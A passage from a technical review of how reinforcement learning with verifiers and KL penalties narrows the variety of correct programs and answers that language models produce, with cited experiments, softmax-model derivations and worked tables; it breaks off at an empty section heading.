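How diverse a model's correct programs appear depends heavily on the measure. Qwen3-4B's correct programs are equally diverse on MBPP and TACO by average similarity, but they form about nine times as many effective clusters on MBPP. Part of that gap may come from sample size, since 200 attempts yield about 145 correct programs on MBPP and 48 on TACO, and a larger set can contain more clusters. A few prompts with very many clusters could also raise the average. On MBPP, Olmo3-7B has the most varied correct programs by similarity but the fewest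 clusters.

How a trainer assigns credit within a group of attempts also affects diversity. Le Bronnec and colleagues trained the same base models with an objective that rewards a program only if removing it would change whether the group contains a success. JPlag diversity rose in 66.9% of comparisons with the base model. Among correct programs, it ended higher than under the ordinary reward for all nine combinations of model and dataset. But pass@1 ended lower in eight of the nine, and the group size was 10 instead of 32. Some of the extra diversity may therefore be due to the policies having improved less.

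Programs became more alike, but under the ordinary correctness reward, pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is correct, rose by 10.6 percentage points on average and fell in only 5.6% of comparisons. In mathematics, however, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that pass@32 was lower after Dr. GRPO training than in the base model on four of six benchmarks. The largest drop, from 0.875 to 0.767, was on a competition set called AMC23. Neither result measures the variety of outputs for a given problem, because pass@k depends only on whether outputs are valid.

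The finished preference-tuned code models that Shypula and colleagues compared fit the ModeBench pattern. They produced more distinct valid programs in total, but with more repetition among the valid ones.

### When some valid programs earn more than others

In two studies of program writing, the reward depended on whether a program passed and, if it did, on how well it performed. This directly favoured some valid programs over others, which makes a loss of variety less surprising.

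One of these is the Stan experiment in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 200 steps to write small regression models in Stan, a language for statistical modelling. Each regression model had one unknown parameter, and its reward depended on the probability it reported for held-out data. A program that failed to compile received a penalty. Each step used 256 programs, 16 for each of 16 prompts, sampled at a temperature of 1.7, which makes unlikely tokens more common than at the usual setting of 1.

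Even so, the share of unique programs dropped to about 5%, not counting minor variations. Distinct valid programs therefore made up at most about 5% of the total at the end, though the separate curve for programs that compile doesn't show how many of the unique ones were valid. If the share refers to a single batch, 5% is about 13 programs, which is fewer than one for each of the 16 prompts, so the policy had probably begun to give the same program for different prompts.

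The researchers report that the outputs converged on a small set of correct programs and that progress slowed as variety disappeared. They caution that they can't tell from their records which caused which. The evidence comes from one final run on a task that leaves little room for different solutions. Compiling is also a weak test of validity here, because a program can compile and still report probabilities that don't come from a proper statistical model.

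In the other study, *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the model designed machines instead of producing statistics. It wrote a program that attached wheels, hinges, springs and other parts to one another, and the verifier, the physics simulator of the building game Besiege, tested the machine. Invalid machines received no reward, while valid ones received a score, which in the throwing task depended on how far and how high they threw a boulder.

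Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 9,982 example machines and then trained it with GRPO. On the throwing task, the share of valid machines and the best score both rose during training while token entropy fell. These results are consistent with the policy narrowing to fewer designs, but they would also appear if it had only stopped making broken machines it was uncertain about. The researchers also examined the designs and found that training moved parts, added supports and changed orientations, but mostly kept the same mechanism. Once the policy had concentrated on one family of designs, it rarely found a different one.

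This is better evidence of narrowing than the entropy curve, because it concerns working designs. It is still a judgement from examples, without a count of distinct valid machines. The validity result also doesn't hold for every task, since the change in validity by the end of training depended on what the machine had to do.

### Curves that fall because validity falls

When a policy gets worse at its task, the resulting drop in pass@10 can be mistaken for a loss of variety. Aphale and Liu (2026) give an example in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. They used supervised fine-tuning to train copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for 1.0 to 5.8 passes over 5,000 programming problems, then trained each copy for 400 steps of GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty. Every 50 GRPO steps, they sampled 20 programs for each of 40 test problems.

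The copies with more supervised training started with higher validity but did worse under GRPO. Before GRPO, average pass@1 was 0.151 for the copy with one pass of supervised training and 0.187 for the copy with 5.8 passes. During GRPO, the best pass@10, averaged over three seeds, was 0.806 for the one-pass copy and 0.481 for the 5.8-pass copy.

Aphale and Liu give step-by-step values for one seed:

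| Supervised passes | pass@10 at step 50 | Later values |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.748 | Highest at step 250, 0.824, then within 5% of that to step 400 |
| 5.8 | 0.527 | 0.176 at step 200, 0.331 at step 400 |

The heavily trained copy's pass@10 never returned to its step-50 value. But its pass@1 also fell, from 0.085 at step 50 to 0.020 at step 200, which is enough to explain the drop. For a given average pass@1, average pass@10 is highest when every problem has the same pass@1, so it can be at most 0.59 when average pass@1 is 0.085 and 0.18 when it is 0.020. The policy was close to these limits at both steps, so pass@10 fell because fewer programs passed. We can't tell from these figures whether the remaining valid programs were more alike.

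They also don't locate a peak, because the first evaluation during GRPO was at step 50 and the best value may have come earlier. A separate test with 128 samples per problem and three seeds put this copy's pass@10 at 0.700 before GRPO and 0.553 after it. However, the two tests gave different levels. For the copy with one supervised pass, values during training stayed above 0.78 from step 250 to the end, while the 128-sample test gave 0.597 after GRPO.

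Aphale and Liu attribute the failure to low entropy. When a policy writes nearly the same program eight times, the programs tend to all pass or all fail, and such groups give GRPO no training signal. When validity is below 0.083, most groups of eight contain no success. This explains why recovery is hard once validity has fallen to 0.020, but it explains the initial fall less well, because validity began at 0.187, where most groups should still have contained both successes and failures.

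DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B did not show the same failure. After the same range of supervised training, its validity was between 0.351 and 0.413, and its pass@10 rose slightly after GRPO at every depth tested, by 0.003 to 0.024. On the same test, pass@10 fell for all the Qwen copies, by 0.017 to 0.148. Long supervised training therefore doesn't always make a policy unsuitable for GRPO. Starting validity seems to matter, although the two models also differ in size and family.

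Training runs by d'Aliberti and colleagues with Qwen2.5-7B and MaxRL make it easier to distinguish narrowing from lost validity. They used one seed per task and reported values from several points during training. None of the tasks required the model to write ordinary code.

| Task | pass@8 during training | PCMD at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 0.47 at the start, about 0.62 at update 960, 0.631 at the end | 0.001 |
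| Graph colouring | 0.68 at update 192, about 0.70 at update 576, 0.39 at update 960, 0.396 at the end | 0.055 |
| MathIR | 0.227 at the start, 0.365 at update 576, 0.217 at update 768, 0 from update 960 | Undefined |
| PantryPlan | 0.88 at the start, a slight rise, then 0.760 at the end | 0.384 |

On MathIR, the number of distinct valid outputs fell to zero because the model stopped producing valid outputs. Distinct@8 was at least 0.365 at update 576, since each solved prompt contributes at least one mode, but none of the final 4,096 responses passed. On Countdown, pass@8 rose and then held steady, and at the end almost all valid answers to a given prompt were the same. Narrowing would produce this result, but without a starting PCMD, we can't tell how much of the concentration came from training.

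### Rises, falls and what differs between the setups

Sorting the findings by direction separates the total number of valid outputs from the variety within them.

| Direction | Finding | Type of record |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | More distinct valid programs in total from preference-tuned code models (Shypula and colleagues) | Finished models |
| Rise, in some averages | distinct@8 on ModeBench, where gains in validity outweigh lost alternatives (d'Aliberti and colleagues) | Before and after |
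| Fall | PCMD on ModeBench, in 14 of 15 cases for Qwen2.5-3B (d'Aliberti and colleagues) | Before and after, with checkpoints between |
| Fall | Variety among valid programs from preference-tuned code models (Shypula and colleagues) | Finished models |
| Fall, failures included | Unique share of Stan programs (*Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*) | Training curve |
| Fall, failures included | Token entropy in machine design (Zhang and colleagues) | Training curve |
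| Fall, with validity | pass@10 after long supervised training of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B (Aphale and Liu) | Training curve |
| Mixed | JPlag diversity on MBPP, CodeContests and TACO (Le Bronnec and colleagues) | Before and after, with training curves |

Some of the disagreement comes from how diversity is measured. PCMD and the within-valid comparison by Shypula and colleagues exclude failed programs, and both mostly fall. The JPlag diversity that Le Bronnec and colleagues report for the change from the base model includes failed programs. It can therefore rise when a policy replaces one repeated wrong program with several working ones, and fall when a policy stops producing a variety of wrong programs.

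Repeated training on the same prompts might explain some of the rest, but the number of attempts per prompt doesn't match the results. Eight passes with 16 attempts give each ModeBench prompt 128 attempts. On MBPP, 15 passes with 32 attempts give 480 over a full run, yet the policies there kept a good deal of variety. The Stan policy generated 51,200 programs for at most 64 combinations of prompt and instructions, an average of at least 800 each. If repetition alone determined the outcome, the MBPP policies should have narrowed more than the ModeBench ones. The two measures aren't on a common scale, but the contrast suggests that the length and freedom of the answer matter too.

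The choice of checkpoint could also hide a late fall in variety. Le Bronnec and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best validation pass@10, while d'Aliberti and colleagues compared policies after all eight passes. If a programming run narrowed after its best checkpoint, its outputs would look more varied under the first rule than under the second.

Finally, the size of the updates matters even when the task and model stay the same. For Qwen2.5-0.5B under Dr. GRPO, d'Aliberti and colleagues tried a quarter of the usual learning rate. Final PCMD was 0.062 on graph colouring and 0.077 on PantryPlan, compared with 0.003 and 0.000 in the main runs. Final pass@8 was also higher, at 0.429 instead of 0.325 on graph colouring and 0.600 instead of 0.531 on PantryPlan. The slower runs still ended with little variety, but they solved more prompts without losing more variety than the main runs.

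## Why does training settle on outputs that are already likely and easy?

Slower training barely helped on ModeBench, so large updates can't fully explain the narrowing. A binary verifier also gives every valid program the same reward. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that a policy earns the maximum expected reward whether it always writes the same valid program or spreads its probability evenly over all of them.

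The trainer can reinforce only what the policy samples. If six programs in a group of eight pass, and five of those six use a loop, the trainer reinforces the loop five times and the alternative once, by the same amount each time.

### Equal rewards in a softmax model

The simplest model of this process gives each possible output one adjustable number, its logit. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k), and each mode counts as a single output. The expected reward is then P, and gradient ascent on P changes the logits at these rates:

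- valid output: dz_i/dt = p_i(1 − P)
- invalid output: dz_i/dt = p_i(0 − P)

The term in brackets is the output's reward minus the average reward. The factor p_i appears because an output contributes to an update only when the policy samples it.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general equation for any fixed rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, it gives the following for two valid modes i and j:

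d ln(p_i/p_j)/dt = (p_i − p_j)(1 − P)

As long as some samples fail, training widens the probability gap between the more common valid output and the rarer one. Among invalid outputs, the most common one loses probability fastest.

The rarer mode can still become more common while validity is rising. An output's probability grows at a relative rate equal to the change in its own logit minus the probability-weighted average change in all the logits. That average is (1 − P)S_v − P·S_i, where S_v is the sum of the squared probabilities of the valid outputs and S_i is the same sum for the invalid ones. For a valid mode j, this gives

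dp_j/dt = p_j[(1 − P)(p_j − S_v) + P·S_i]

Two made-up policies, each with two valid modes and one invalid output, show the two possible results for the rarer mode.

| Policy | Common mode | Rarer mode | Invalid output | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most samples fail | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Rate of change | +0.0183 | +0.0070 | −0.0253 | +0.0253 |
| Most samples pass | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
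| Rate of change | +0.0192 | −0.0046 | −0.0146 | +0.0146 |

When most samples fail, both valid modes gain probability, although the rarer one's share of the valid probability shrinks. When most samples pass, the more likely one gains 0.0192, with 0.0146 coming from failures and 0.0046 from the rarer mode, so the rarer solution is disappearing even though the total probability of a valid output is still rising.

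These are separate policies, not two moments in one run. In this model, the sum of all the logits stays constant during a run, and so does exp(−z_j) − exp(−z_i) for any two valid outputs. Together, these two quantities determine the whole path. The path below starts from the policy whose samples mostly fail, with training time in arbitrary units.

| Time | P | Common mode | Rarer mode | distinct@8 |
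|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.114 | 1.58 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.134 | 1.68 |
| 22 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.080 | 1.49 |
| 61 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.045 | 1.31 |
| 1,200 | 0.9996 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.08 |

The number of distinct valid outputs can therefore rise, peak and fall while validity keeps climbing, even when both solutions earn the same reward. This doesn't require reward hacking or a difference in quality between the two solutions, only that one starts out more likely than the other.

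The example puts all the invalid probability on a single wrong output, which makes S_i large. But programs can fail in many ways, and if the failures are scattered, S_i is close to zero. In that case, a valid mode gains probability only while its share of the valid probability, q_j, is greater than P(1 − PCMD). For shares of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, PCMD is 0.46. At P = 0.10 the threshold is 0.054, so all three modes gain. At P = 0.50 it is 0.27, so the two rarer modes lose. Because the threshold rises with validity, minor modes tend to grow early in training and shrink later.

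If one valid mode starts ahead, the softmax model collapses onto it completely in the limit, which fits Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse onto one outcome is inevitable. But with binary rewards, as validity approaches 1, the ratio between outcomes grows more slowly than the exponential rate they describe, because the factor 1 − P shrinks. In the table, the rarer mode takes about 50 units of time to fall from 0.134 to 0.045 and more than 1,100 to fall from there to 0.010. Late in the run, the ratio grows roughly with the square root of training time, so a run of ordinary length could end with several modes intact.

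GRPO speeds up this last part without changing the path the policy follows on a single prompt. It divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which, for large groups, replaces 1 − P in the equation with √((1 − P)/P). At P = 0.90, this raises the factor from 0.10 to 0.33.

### How rare modes drop out of finite samples

The equations describe average updates, but an actual group contains perhaps 8 or 16 programs and may include none from a rare valid mode. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyses this effect in a simplified form of training. The trainer draws N outputs from the base model, gives a reward of 1 to the valid ones it finds and 0 to everything else, and then solves exactly for the policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty.

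Under the selection-bias proposition, a valid output with a higher base probability is at least as likely to gain from training as a less probable one, because the trainer has to sample an output before it can reward it. The chance of sampling an output at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the output's probability and N is the number of samples. With 16 samples, that chance is 81% for an output with a probability of 0.10 and 15% for one with a probability of 0.01.

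A valid output that would have become more likely in training can become less likely if the samples miss it. Suppose the base model gives A a probability of 0.10, B 0.05 and the failures a combined 0.85, and β is set so that a reward of 1 multiplies an output's relative weight by ten. If the samples include both A and B, the trained policy gives A a probability of 0.43 and B 0.21. If they include A but miss B, the trainer scores B as a failure, and the policy gives A 0.53 and B 0.026, about half of B's original probability.

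Gai and colleagues also prove that if the trainer knows every valid output, each one gains probability in proportion to its base probability. They call this result reinforcement bias and present it as a second cause of collapse, but by itself it causes no narrowing in the sense used here. In the example, A gains 0.33 and B gains 0.16, so the gap between them widens, but A is still exactly twice as likely as B and PCMD hasn't changed.

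The softmax model gives a different result because the change in an output's logit, instead of its probability, is proportional to its current probability. Adding to a logit multiplies the output's probability, so the mode with the larger addition grows by a larger factor. In the analysis by Gai and colleagues, any narrowing among valid outputs must come from those missing from the samples.

Their trainer samples only once, whereas a real one returns to the same prompt. A mode with a probability of 0.01 has a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 128 attempts, the number each ModeBench prompt received in the main experiments, if its probability holds steady in the meantime. Lochab and colleagues describe what can happen between visits as a loop with four stages:

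1. More probable modes appear more often in the samples.
2. Each appearance adds a push, so those modes receive larger total updates.
3. The ratio between common and rare modes widens, which makes the next group of samples more lopsided.
4. The rare modes become too improbable to appear in most groups, and the trainer stops reinforcing them.

Lochab and colleagues tested the loop on a toy policy, a softmax over a set of outputs small enough that they could read the whole distribution at every step. Three of the outputs were correct. Each correct output appeared in proportion to its probability, the more common ones received larger updates, and the log-ratio between the dominant and minority outputs grew. Most of the probability ended up on the output that was most likely at the start. When the outputs began with equal probabilities, the policy still collapsed onto whichever correct output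 happened to be over-represented.

Chance imbalances between modes are hard to avoid. If a group contains eight valid programs drawn from four equally likely modes, the probability of getting exactly two from each is less than 4%. The imbalance affects training only if the group also contains a failure.

Lochab and colleagues compare the process to Pólya's urn, in which each draw adds more balls of the colour drawn. Early luck can have a lasting effect in the urn, but the urn is milder than the softmax model because a colour's expected share never changes and every colour keeps some share in the long run. In the softmax model, the leading mode has an advantage on average from the first step, in addition to any luck.

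The toy experiment confirms that the algebra works in the setting it was written for, but two of the paper's claims about rare modes are too strong. The first is that a valid output missing from the samples must lose probability. That holds when few samples fail. When many fail, the update also lowers the probability of the failed outputs, and an unsampled mode can gain some of the probability they lose. In the earlier policy whose samples mostly fail, the probability of a valid mode too rare to sample would grow on average by about 10% per unit of time.

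Recovering a mode that has become rare is possible but unlikely in a short run. A mode with a probability of 0.001 appears in about one of every 63 groups of 16 attempts, and has a 12% chance of appearing at least once in 128 attempts. d'Aliberti and colleagues, who extend the analysis to modes defined by a verifier, claim only that recovery becomes difficult, not that the loss is irreversible. It becomes difficult because a mode's chance of appearing and its expected contribution to the update approach zero together.

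### Outputs that share parameters

The softmax model assumes very small steps, leaves out GRPO's clipping rule, and covers one prompt at a time. Its most serious simplification is that each output has its own logit, so reinforcing one output affects the others only because probabilities must sum to 1. A language model instead uses the same parameters for every output. Programs A and B from the summing task differ only in their variable names, so an update that makes A more likely will probably make B more likely too.

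Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, express this interaction as a number. When the trainer updates on output j, the log-probability of output i changes by approximately

η · A_j · K_ij

where η is the learning rate, A_j is output j's advantage, and K_ij is the dot product of the two outputs' gradients. A positive K_ij means that rewarding one output also raises the other, and a negative K_ij means that it lowers the other.

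Huang and colleagues used a second language model to sort correct solutions by method. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written the solutions to problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. They then calculated K_ij for pairs of solutions to the same problem. The values were much more positive for pairs that used the same method than for pairs that used different methods, which had weak or negative values. This supports treating a whole method, instead of each exact text, as the unit that gains or loses probability in the softmax model. It also suggests that reinforcing one method can sometimes suppress another directly. These measurements come from mathematics, so loops and formulas in code may not be coupled in the same way.

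Sharing can also help a solution that the policy can reach in many ways. Sinha and colleagues used GRPO to train a policy to move across a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The policy reached both early in training, but by the end nearly every attempt went to the destination with 35 paths, even with an entropy bonus.

If each path had its own logit and all paths started equally likely, no path would have had a lead, and the two destinations would have stayed at 35 to 7 on average. The grid policy instead chooses individual moves, which many paths share, so a success on one path can make others to the same destination more likely. An algorithm that a programmer can write correctly in dozens of slightly different ways may have a similar advantage over one with only a few correct versions.

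### Why the winners are often simple

If the policy first chooses an approach and then tries to implement it, the average reward for choosing that approach is the fraction of its implementations that pass. A verifier that only passes or fails finished programs therefore rewards reliable approaches more, on average, than unreliable ones. The proof by Sinha and colleagues covers this case because it requires only that each choice have a fixed average reward.

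Say a simple approach passes 90% of the time and an intricate one 30%. If the policy tries each half the time, the average reward is 0.60 and the log-ratio moves towards the simple approach at a rate of

0.5 × (0.90 − 0.60) − 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.60) = 0.30

If the pass rates were equal, it wouldn't move at all. If the policy starts by trying the simple approach only 30% of the time, the rate is still 0.25. With two approaches and fixed pass rates, the more reliable one always gains, though slowly if the policy rarely tries it. Which approach the policy tries more often at the start decides the outcome only when the two are about equally reliable.

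The complex approach could catch up if the policy learned to implement it better. But as the policy samples the simple approach more often, it has fewer attempts at the complex one to learn from.

Short programs are often more reliable because they have fewer places to make a mistake. If each line has a 98% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a 10-line program passes 82% of the time and a 40-line program 45%, even if both use good algorithms.

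A program's length can also affect how strongly training reinforces it. The original version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* averages the objective over the tokens in each output. If two valid programs have 20 and 40 tokens, each token in the shorter one gets twice the weight. This includes the token where the two programs diverge, so training favours the shorter program's approach even when both have the same advantage. Dr. GRPO removes this division by length.

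*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of training that settled on simple choices. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, to propose improvements to the code that trains a small language model called nanoGPT. An automated system turned each proposal into code changes and ran the resulting program for a fixed time. The reward was one divided by the validation loss, a measure of prediction error, or zero if the run failed. Training used a single prompt, with 128 proposals per epoch.

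At epoch 0, 51 of the 128 proposals used one of two common ideas. The first was to replace RMSNorm, a method of rescaling the numbers inside the network, with the similar LayerNorm, and the second was to average the model's parameters over successive checkpoints. By epoch 68, 119 of the 128 proposals used one of them. Average reward had risen from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best reward in each epoch fluctuated without a clear upward trend.

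Although the reward was graded, it gave the policy little incentive to look for better ideas, because it depended far more on whether the code ran than on how low its loss was. The unmodified code had a loss of 3.255, worth a reward of 0.307. The best loss that Si and colleagues found on this task, in a separate evolutionary search with a stronger model, was 3.141, worth 0.318. The reward gap between a failed run and an ordinary one was about 27 times as large as the gap between an ordinary run and the best one. An idea that matched the best loss would have earned less on average than a safe idea at the baseline loss if its code ran less than 96% as often.

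The policy's reasoning traces also shortened rapidly, while its proposals stayed about the same length. Si and colleagues compared the 30% of proposals with the longest traces to the 30% with the shortest over the first 20 epochs, and found that those with long traces ran successfully less often. They suggest that longer reasoning produced more complex ideas, which were harder to implement, so training favoured short reasoning. This is plausible, but they found only a correlation and didn't test whether shortening the traces makes proposals more likely to run.

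The two ideas already accounted for 40% of the proposals at epoch 0, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being likely from the effect of being easy. The count also includes proposals that failed to run, and because it groups proposals by topic, it doesn't show how much those about checkpoint averaging differed from one another.

### Why narrowing continues after every sample passes

Since a group in which every program passes produces no update, one might expect the remaining modes on a solved prompt to be safe.

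Training settles on likely and easy outputs partly because a solved prompt still produces an occasional failure. At P = 0.99, about 15% of groups of 16 contain at least one failure. In a group with exactly one, each of the 15 valid programs receives an advantage of +0.26 and the failure receives −3.87. Bay and Yearick's formula then gives an update multiplier of 0.24, nearly half its maximum of 0.5. The common valid modes receive most of the upward pushes in these groups, as in any other.

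However, narrowing could continue even if a prompt never produced another failure, because updates from other prompts change the same parameters. If training on one problem makes the policy more likely to use a loop, it may also become more likely to use one on problems where every sample already passes. The softmax model can't represent this, since each prompt has its own logits. The K_ij values Huang and colleagues measured don't show it either, because they compared solutions to the same problem.

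Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found evidence of such transfer in mathematics. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Base on two problem sets, of 7,500 and 3,840 questions, and kept a running count of the different final answers each policy gave to each training question. For comparison, they drew the same number of samples from the fixed base model.

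During training, the policies produced fewer different answers than the base model, both on average over all the questions and on the questions they had not yet solved. The drop on unsolved questions is the important result because every sample on them had failed, so the rewards there did not push the policy to change its answers. Song and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety had spread from the solved questions to the unsolved ones. Their training also included a KL penalty, which applies to solved and unsolved questions alike, but it pulls the policy towards the base model and should have helped to preserve variety.

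The effect reduced accuracy. Early in training, the policies solved new questions faster than repeated sampling from the base model did. They later slowed down and ended up solving fewer questions in total than the base model did with the same number of samples.

This is indirect evidence about valid programs, though, because all the answers to unsolved questions were wrong, so the measurement shows a loss of variety among wrong answers. The trained policy and the base model also left different questions unsolved, which may account for some of the gap. A policy that had simply become more confident in its next token everywhere would produce much the same result.

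ModeBench gives more direct evidence because its verifier counts valid modes on test prompts that the policy never trained on. Rewards for those prompts therefore can't have caused the fall in the number of Python prompts that Qwen2.5-3B solved in several ways. The policy had learned narrower habits on the training prompts and applied them to new ones. For instance, a habit of always returning the smallest divisor would select one mode on every prompt of this type. But the test prompts closely resemble the training prompts, so the result doesn't show whether narrowing on one kind of programming task would spread to a very different one.

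Narrowing can happen without transfer between prompts. Si and colleagues trained on a single prompt, so the rise from 51 to 119 proposals can't have come from updates on other prompts. Their graded reward also still differed among proposals that ran, so the advantages didn't fall to zero just because every program in a group worked. Transfer matters more for a policy trained on many prompts with a binary verifier, because removing a solved prompt from the training set stops its own updates, but updates on other prompts can still make its remaining solutions less likely.

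## What does a KL penalty preserve, and why does narrowing continue under it?

A KL penalty lowers the policy's reward as it moves away from the base model. Under a weak penalty, the best possible policy passes the verifier almost every time and keeps valid solutions in the same proportions as the base model. Real policies trained under the penalty still narrow because, at common penalty strengths, losing a solution lowers the penalized reward very little, and the penalty does little to restore a solution that has become rare.

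### The best possible policy under the penalty

For one prompt, the penalised objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ_y π(y)·ln(π(y)/a(y))

where π is the policy, a is the base model and r(y) is the reward for output y. The second sum is the KL divergence KL(π‖a), which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Since r(y) equals β·ln(exp(r(y)/β)), the two sums combine into one:

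J(π) = −β·Σ_y π(y)·ln[π(y) / (a(y)·exp(r(y)/β))]

Let Z be the total of a(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, and let p(y) = a(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, which is a proper probability distribution. Then

J(π) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖p)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is never positive, so J is highest when π equals p. Maximising the penalised reward therefore means matching the target distribution p. Marc Dymetman gives this derivation in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and traces the distribution-matching view to earlier work, including Khalifa et al. (2021) and Korbak et al. (2022).

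Dividing the target's probability for one output by its probability for another removes Z:

p(y₁)/p(y₂) = a(y₁)/a(y₂) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

If the two outputs earn the same reward, the exponential is 1, so the ideal policy keeps the base model's ratio between them at any penalty strength β. For example, if the base model solves the summing task with a loop 100 times as often as with the formula, so does the ideal policy.

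Small differences in reward change the ratio greatly. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example in which β is 0.001, a common setting, and a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³. When the reward is graded, such as with a bonus for faster programs, and the penalty is weak, the ideal policy therefore writes almost nothing except the highest-scoring outputs.

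A binary reward multiplies the weight of every valid output by the same factor, exp(1/β). The ideal policy's validity depends on that factor and on the base model's validity:

| β | Factor | Base validity 0.01 | Base validity 0.10 | Base validity 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.996 | 0.9996 | above 0.9999 |

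As β approaches zero, the ideal policy approaches the filtered model, which is the base model conditioned on passing the verifier. The filtered model gives each valid output its base probability divided by the base model's probability of passing, and gives invalid outputs zero probability. Among all distributions that produce only valid outputs, it has the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

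The filtered model's solutions are exactly as varied as the base model's valid solutions. For the earlier three-mode prompt, with base validity of 0.10 and shares of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, PCMD stays at 0.46 for every β, while distinct@8 rises from 0.67 in the base model to 2.40 in the filtered model. If a run passed through the ideal policies in order of falling β, the number of distinct valid outputs would not peak and then fall. If that number peaks in a KL-penalised run on a binary reward, the policy must have moved away from the ideal policies.

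### Losing a solution costs very little

KL divergence measures how far a policy is from the base model, which is different from how much variety it has lost. The three policies below, all for that prompt, produce only valid programs. The figures hold if the programs within each mode keep their relative probabilities.

| Shares of the three modes | PCMD | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.46 | 2.303 |
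| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.67 | 2.627 |
| 0.994, 0.004, 0.002 | 0.01 | 2.628 |

The most varied and least varied policies have almost the same KL divergence from the base model, so you could not distinguish them by logging it during training. Most of the divergence, 2.303 in each case, comes from no longer producing invalid outputs.

The table also shows how weak the penalty is. Abandoning two of the three solutions adds 0.325 to the KL divergence. At β = 0.001, this lowers the objective by 0.000325, which one additional pass in about 3,000 samples would offset. Dropping those solutions would therefore raise the objective if it made the policy slightly more reliable.

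But a small cost should still matter when validity is equal, since nothing else then separates the policies. To see why training can narrow the policy anyway, we can add the penalty to the softmax model from the previous section. An output's effective reward becomes

R_i = r_i − β·ln(p_i/a_i)

and its logit changes at the rate p_i(R_i − R̄), where R̄ is the policy's average effective reward. At the start of training the policy equals the base model, so every logarithm is zero and the penalty has no effect on the first update. The more common valid mode pulls ahead just as it would without a penalty.

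Suppose training has moved the earlier two-mode policy from 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85 (the failures) to 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01. The ratio between the valid modes has grown from 2 to about 19. The log of that ratio is now changing at a rate of

0.0089 − 0.27β

The first number is the effect of the verifier's reward, which widens the gap, and the second is the effect of the KL penalty, which closes it. The two effects balance when β is about 0.033. At β = 0.001, the reward's effect is about 33 times as strong as the penalty's, so the policy keeps narrowing.

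The failures that drive the widening eventually become so rare that the penalty outweighs their effect. With the same ratio between the modes and β = 0.001, this happens when validity passes roughly 99.98%. Returning to the base model's ratio would then take thousands of units of time, whereas the earlier softmax run took about 60 units to reach a similar ratio. The recovery is slow because the penalty's push on a rare mode, like the verifier's, is multiplied by that mode's own probability. The policy can therefore stay far from the target for an entire training run, even when the target is right.

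### When the policy can't represent the filtered model

Dymetman emphasizes another obstacle more. The derivation above lets π be any distribution, but a neural network can represent only some distributions, and the filtered model may not be one of them. A policy that repeats one valid program is easy to represent because it only has to learn the next token at each step. To match the filtered model, the policy would need the right probability for each continuation wherever valid programs diverge, and those probabilities depend on how likely each continuation is to pass.

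For two policies, π and π′, with validities μ and μ′, the difference in the objective is

J(π′) − J(π) = (μ′ − μ) − β·[KL(π′‖a) − KL(π‖a)]

As β shrinks, any difference in validity outweighs any difference in closeness to the base model. Dymetman illustrates this with five outputs, three of them valid, and a base model that produces a valid output half the time.

| Policy | Validity | Shares of the valid outputs | PCMD | KL from the base model |
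|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the filtered model | 0.93 | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Lopsided | 0.98 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.19 | 1.22 |

The lopsided policy gains 0.05 in validity and adds 0.78 to the KL divergence, so it has the higher objective when β is below about 0.064. If a network could represent both of these policies but not the filtered model, training with β below this value would favour the lopsided one.

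Something similar can happen in the earlier choice between a simple approach that passes 90% of the time and an intricate one that passes 30%. If the base model tries them equally often, the filtered model would use the simple approach for 75% of its programs and the intricate one for 25%, and both would always work. Suppose instead that the policy can change how often it tries each approach but can't learn to write either one more reliably. The difference in pass rates then acts as a reward gap of 0.6, and the optimal policy multiplies the odds of choosing the simple approach by exp(0.6/β). At β = 0.1, that means 403 simple programs for every intricate one. A real policy can also improve its implementations, so this is a limiting case and doesn't predict the ratio in practice.

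### The bigram experiment

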